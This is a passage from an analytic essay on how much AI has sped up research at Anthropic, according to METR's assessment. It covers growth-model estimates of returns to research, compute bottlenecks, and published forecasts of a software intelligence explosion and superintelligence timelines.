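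The top row is hard to reconcile with a low labour weight, such as the 0.25 that Anthropic's April estimate implied. At that weight, and with compute on trend, AI would have needed to make staff 16 times as productive, which is more than they reported even in informal polls. In October, staff voting with emoji reactions on Slack put their average speedup from the best internal model at about 12 times. METR treated these votes as weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. If even 12 is too high, then labour's weight is above 0.25, research compute rose above its trend, or AI caused less than 80% of the acceleration.

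Cotra's estimate is higher than Kwa's because it assumes that compute didn't grow any faster. Doubling overall progress takes a two- to threefold speedup in finding better algorithms. With equal weights on labour and compute, the required uplift in researchers' productivity is the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9. Cotra then raises it to perhaps 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and AI must help more and more just to hold the new pace. If Anthropic had instead scaled its experiments in step with its researchers' productivity, an uplift of 2 to 3 would have been enough at the start, and less capable AI researchers could have provided it.

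An uplift of 12 would be too high to match the measured acceleration. With a weight of 0.55 and no extra compute, it would make research 3.9 times as fast and overall progress about three times as fast, just above METR's highest estimate. The staff were probably rating only the tasks they now do with AI. At the other extreme, Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The measured acceleration is above that in every analysis except those near the bottom of METR's range.

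### How to tell the readings apart

Three explanations remain possible for most of the acceleration. AI may have raised research labour while compute followed its old trend. It may have raised labour and led Anthropic to add compute in step. Or something else may have done it, such as hiring. They predict different things about Anthropic's internal records, relative to the trend before October 2025:

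| Measurement | AI labour only | AI labour with matching compute | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute per researcher | On trend | Above trend by the same factor as the uplift | Below trend |
| Number of experiments | Above trend, but smaller on average | Above trend, at the usual size | Above trend, but smaller on average |
| Experiments per researcher | Above trend | Above trend | On trend or below |

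Counting experiments won't distinguish between the first two explanations. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and another said that they can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Both remarks fit either explanation. If AI doubled the number of experiments and compute stayed on trend, the average experiment would have half as much compute as it otherwise would, and this would be visible in the job logs.

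The logs would have to separate compute for research agents from compute for experiments. Compute for agents, such as the internal coding inference whose share grew 100-fold at OpenAI, is used for AI labour, so an increase in it supports METR's reading, whereas an increase in compute for experiments supports Tadepalli's. The metrics that Anthropic has begun to publish could help, but they would need to go back to early 2024, because a single snapshot can't show a departure from trend.

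Holding compute flat would instead test how much compute matters. Suppose a lab that normally quadruples its R&D compute every year kept it constant for a year, with everything else unchanged. At a labour weight of 0.55, research would end the year at 54% of the pace it would otherwise have reached (4^−0.45). At a weight of 0.9, at which METR's 80% would nearly hold, it would still reach 87%. A lab with competitors is unlikely to freeze its whole compute budget, but it could freeze the compute budgets of a few randomly chosen teams and let their use of AI agents grow as usual.

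## Carrying the estimate into a takeoff forecast

A speedup measured inside one lab shows how much faster research goes now. A takeoff forecast also depends on whether faster research improves the AI researchers enough to speed up research again. Chan and colleagues model this with an equation that economists use for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the lab's software, E is its research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which software quality rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

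growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding labour speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling labour doubles the growth rate of software quality. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 1, the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles, unless the lab adds labour.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, a lab needs about 65% more research labour for every doubling of software quality just to keep up its pace (2^(1.01 ÷ 1.40) = 1.65). The lab has to hire the extra researchers as long as people do the research, but once AI does all of it, better software supplies the labour. If an improvement halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. Labour then rises by 100% with each doubling of software quality, which is more than the 65% needed, so progress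 speeds up.

In the equation, full automation makes E proportional to A, so the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). That rate rises over time only if the returns to research effort, r = λ ÷ β, exceed 1. Here r is 1.39. If r were below 1, progress would slow as software improved, and at exactly 1 it would continue at a steady rate.

Labour is proportional to A only if A measures how many AI researchers a given amount of compute can run. If better software makes them smarter instead, forecasters have to decide how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth. Chan and colleagues call their assumption of proportionality "potentially questionable". In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli objects that counting researchers this way implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work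 on OpenAI's first GPT model.

### Ten times the pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that better software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next one takes 76% as long:

| Doubling of software quality | Length | Months since full automation | Pace at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
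| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14.0 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 0.9 months | 16.0 | 6.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 months | 17.2 | 11.4 |

The pace passes ten times its starting level during the ninth doubling, after about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The example starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in speed when AI systems first take over the research. It also leaves out limits on compute and data.

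### Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r

The values of λ and β are averages from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research input by counting each field's papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. They measured output using earlier estimates of how fast each field's software had improved. The estimates gave only one average growth rate per field, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume steady progress.

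Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies wholly above 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so progress in either could fade after automation. Keeping β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months shows what these ranges mean for speed:

| r | Length of the second doubling | Time until the pace is tenfold |
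|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 6.9 months | never |
| 1.07 | 4.3 months | 7 years |
| 1.2 | 3.9 months | 31 months |
| 1.39 | 3.4 months | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 2.4 months | 9 months |
| 3.21 | 1.0 months | 5 months |

Even r doesn't determine the timing, because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. Halving both exponents leaves r at 1.39 but lengthens the 17 months to 32. This matters because Ho and Whitfill consider a λ above 1 unrealistic. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, even though some of them will duplicate each other's work. They hope the data can still determine the ratio, even if not the individual exponents.

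Counting papers misses research that spills over from other fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer of the network), an idea that owes much to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore also tried measuring input by OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022. Staff had grown about 2.3-fold a year and compute spending 3.7-fold, while training efficiency had tripled. In natural logarithms, with a weight of 0.67 on compute, the ratio of output to input is

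r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

The same team estimated r for language models at 1.9 with one method and just under 1 with another. The lower figure leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise r. Most estimates are also too low because they leave out gains from post-training. But some software gains, such as innovations that work best at large scale, were possible only because training runs were growing, and Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower when compute is fixed.

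### Holding experiment compute fixed

The equation so far treats research as pure labour. If research effort combines labour and experiment compute (K) in a Cobb-Douglas formula with a labour weight of a, E is replaced by E^a × K^(1 − a). Full automation makes E grow with A, but K stays where it is. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(aλ − β), and progress speeds up only if

aλ > β, or a × r > 1

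Ho and Whitfill derive this condition themselves. Under it, a labour weight of about a third reduces each of their estimates to a third of its value. The highest falls from 1.9 to 0.63, so all of them are then below 1.

Chan and colleagues don't apply the condition to their example. Putting their λ and β into it gives a threshold of 1.01 ÷ 1.40, or 0.72. This threshold and the figures in the next table are new calculations, not published forecasts:

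| Labour weight | aλ − β | Each doubling compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.59 | 51% longer |
| 0.55 | −0.24 | 18% longer |
| 0.72 | 0 | the same |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 16% shorter |
| 1 | 0.39 | 24% shorter |

At Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, progress slows after full automation instead of speeding up. The weights implied by labs' spending are lower still.

Those weights depend on how a lab divides its compute. Ho and Whitfill's lower figure for OpenAI's compute share comes from $700 million of salaries and $1 billion of research compute in 2024, which gives labour a weight of 0.41. With the $4.5 billion of discovery compute estimated earlier, the same salaries give labour a weight of 0.13, and r would have to exceed 7. Including stock awards would raise the weight, but probably not to 0.72, which would require about $11.6 billion in total pay.

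If a × r is below 1, acceleration doesn't feed itself, but progress can still be very fast for a year because automation adds a great deal of labour at once. Suppose automation makes progress ten times as fast on the first day, the first doubling of software quality takes two weeks, and each later doubling takes 18% longer than the one before. Software quality then doubles between ten and eleven times in the first year, which is about four years of progress at today's pace. The pace falls back to today's level only after 22 months and almost 14 doublings.

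### What could overturn the result

The threshold of 0.72 for labour's weight comes from averaging three fields. Using only the language-model estimate of r, which is 1.9, would lower the threshold to 0.53, slightly below Greenblatt's weight of 0.55. If r were 1.2, the threshold would rise to 0.83.

The rate of algorithmic progress matters as much. The next table keeps Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI's staff and compute and varies the yearly gain in training efficiency across the published estimates. The last two columns show a × r, which has to exceed 1:

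| Yearly efficiency gain | Labour weight 0.55 | Labour weight 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 0.67 |

At a labour weight of 0.55, the loop speeds up if efficiency rises more than about 6.8-fold a year, which is well within the uncertainty. At a labour weight of one third, even a tenfold rise a year isn't enough to speed it up.

A different elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and experiments would change the condition itself. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu work out what explosive growth requires when experiment compute is fixed:

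| Elasticity | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β | Labour can take over from experiments almost entirely |
| σ = 1 | aλ > β | Extra labour always helps, in proportion to its weight |
| σ below 1 | β below 0 | Experiments put a ceiling on research effort |

A negative β means that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without help from AI. These conditions apply to the long run. With σ just below 1, the ceiling may be so high that progress speeds up for years before the lab gets near it.

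Whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs is also unsettled. If they don't have to, K rises in step with software quality, as E does, and the condition is again λ > β for any σ.

Finally, labs keep buying chips. If a × r is below 1 and experiment compute keeps growing, progress settles at a steady rate instead of fading:

software doublings per doubling of experiment compute = (1 − a)λ ÷ (β − aλ)

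With λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and a = 0.55, this gives 2.6. If experiment compute doubled every year, software would double every 4.6 months, about as fast as today. If it grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for AI chips, software would double every 2.7 months. In that second case, an automated lab would move faster than today's labs for as long as its chip supply kept growing, but there would be no explosion.

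### How published forecasts treat experiment compute

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model based its forecast on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Both chips and software improved in that model. Later work mostly focused on software progress alone, which made the supply of experiments much more important.

One way to deal with it is to lower r. Davidson reduced a median estimate of r to about 3 because growing compute hadn't increased the number of near-frontier experiments that labs could run. Davidson then lowered the estimate further because, with a fixed stock of chips, researchers can't make the easy discoveries that appear at each new scale.

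In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) leave experiments out of the main equation. They compare how fast AI software improves with how fast the number of human researchers working on it grows. They find that software probably improves faster, which corresponds to an r above 1, and conclude that fully automated labs could build dramatically better systems within months on fixed compute. They discuss the fixed supply of compute separately, as one of two main obstacles, and suggest that efficiency gains could speed up experiments and training. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* includes experiments in its simulation. Labour grows in proportion to software quality while experiment compute stays constant, much as in the condition aλ > β.

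Cunningham and colleagues model AI progress as a network of feedback loops. Better models add research labour, labour adds to research effort, and effort produces better models. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when the one before it rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. If doubling AI labour adds little to research effort because experiments are scarce, even very productive agents won't sustain an acceleration. From a rough calibration, they find that the loops are getting stronger but aren't yet strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. In METR's summary of the paper, two of its authors add that the evidence isn't overwhelming for any single bottleneck, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

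*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, models the whole economy without holding chips fixed. AI workers help design better chips as well as better algorithms, and the extra output pays for more chips. Diminishing returns have historically been much weaker in hardware research than elsewhere, so automating a task there contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the production of goods. In the model, automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

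The 13% is low partly because the model assumes a Cobb-Douglas combination of tasks, so slow progress on the tasks that only people can do never holds back the rest. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, though fast enough automation of new tasks could offset them. Just past the threshold, an explosion could take many decades. One of their rough calculations gives six years if software research is fully automated and a small share of tasks is automated elsewhere. That is much slower than the software-only example, which would reach infinity after 19 months if extrapolated that far, but the six-year calculation doesn't depend on a fixed stock of chips.

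The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, updated its forecast after METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the acceleration due to AI at 1.7 times. Before the assessment, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of that by November 2026. The group kept its existing model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match the new figure. In the remaining futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The group defines that milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI.

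A simpler method, extrapolating "research taste", gave July or September 2027. Research taste is the skill of choosing what to try, and it lets a lab learn more from the same experiments. Extrapolating what staff said about their own productivity gave mid-2028. The February date is the most sensitive to errors about compute, because it assumes that AI caused the full 1.7-fold acceleration. If extra experiment compute caused part of that acceleration, the filter selected the wrong futures.

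| Model | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Fixed, and discussed as an obstacle outside the main equation | Explosion likely unless an obstacle prevents it |
| Cunningham and colleagues | An outside input, so its growth doesn't count towards the loop | Not yet self-sustaining, but strengthening |
| Davidson and colleagues | Grows as AI improves chips and output pays for more | Explosion possible with little automation |
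| Lifland and colleagues | Simulated futures filtered to match an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

### Research that can't happen all at once

A lab with plenty of chips might still have to wait for results. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that standard growth models allow arbitrarily fast progress if enough researchers work at the same time. The equation at the start of this section can give strange results for this reason. With λ at 1.40, a million times the labour would shorten a 4.5-month doubling to about a twentieth of a second.

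Real experiments have steps that must wait for earlier ones. With ten times as many chips, a lab can run ten times as many training runs side by side, but a sequence of three ten-day experiments still takes 30 days. Researchers also have to divide the work, avoid repeating each other and combine what they find. Trammell therefore adds a third quantity to the two in r. It measures how fast tools for working in parallel improve. Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents is one such tool.

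If these tools improve at least as fast as research labour grows, the standard result still holds. If they improve more slowly than labour but faster than software, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has good data on which of these applies. AI researchers can share code, logs and context instantly, so automation might bring a large one-time improvement, but copies of one model also tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time.

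*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines the "generation time", which is how long it takes to go once around the feedback loop. Equations like the one above treat improvement as continuous, so each tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. In reality, a lab has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work.

The difference determines whether progress can grow without limit by a fixed date. In the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, digital researchers double the speed of computers, which halves the time they need for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third half a year, so infinitely many fit into four years. But if each round takes at least a week, at most about 200 fit into four years, and total progress stays finite however much each round achieves. Ord proves that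 growth without limit by a fixed date requires the time per round to shrink towards zero quickly enough. That seems very unlikely, so Ord expects any explosion to be faster than exponential for a while and then settle down.

Progress could still be extremely fast at that point. If each round doubles software quality, cutting the round from six months to one month would raise yearly growth from 4-fold to 4,096-fold. Growth would then stay exponential at this rate until software approached some ceiling.

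Generation time also makes the end of the 17-month example less plausible. The last four doublings take about three months in total, and Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take that long or longer. A lab would need a 16-fold improvement from a single run, or it would have to improve the same model repeatedly through post-training, which is quicker but may stop producing gains. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that the length of the development cycle becomes the limit once research is fast enough. It adds that labs that share improvements can form a self-amplifying system even if none of them would be one alone, which an estimate of r for a single company can miss.

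### Superintelligence within a year

In November 2026, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation "implies superintelligence within a year" if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. The argument starts from Cotra's estimate that AI already makes each researcher there about ten times as productive. Better models should raise that figure, which should bring still better models sooner. Most outside researchers, including the AI 2027 team, had expected this to happen later.

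Some other forecasts are similar. Lifland and colleagues report that a toy model by Davidson gives about a year to superintelligence if software alone can sustain the acceleration. They estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Mowshowitz interprets METR's assessment as showing no clear bottleneck.

Compute is the main reason to doubt the extrapolation. If compute is fixed and labour and experiments have equal weights, as Cotra has them, r must be above 2 for the acceleration to keep compounding, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. A forecast for the next year could still hold, because Anthropic's compute is growing and AI is still taking over new research tasks, and both can speed up progress even when a × r is below 1. But it is risky to assume that the acceleration will keep compounding once AI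 does all the research.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds that the evidence that better models supply more research labour has become much stronger, while the evidence that extra labour speeds up research has changed little. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view, that labour barely helps unless compute speeds up too. But it doesn't test the view that experiments will cap progress at several times today's pace, because progress hasn't got near such a cap. Davidson considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before but thinks "it could still go either way".

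Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions the starting point. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI, so a tenfold uplift may not be needed to explain the measurements. Tadepalli calculates an uplift of about 1.3 from a survey at OpenAI, where the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep using the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 91% of its experiment compute to keep its models, which Tadepalli doubts its researchers would accept. The survey compares new models with an older one and covers a different company, so it probably understates the total uplift at Anthropic. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher,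 but not by much.

Superintelligence could also require more than faster AI research. Tadepalli points out that METR measured progress towards automating research inside an AI lab, and that people who expect superintelligence later often think the hard part comes afterwards, when labs need data from fields where computers can't check the answers. More experiments on the same chips wouldn't supply that data. The burst of ten or eleven doublings in a year would make AI systems much cheaper to train and run, but we can't tell from the models in this section how many doublings separate an excellent AI researcher from a system that surpasses experts at everything else.
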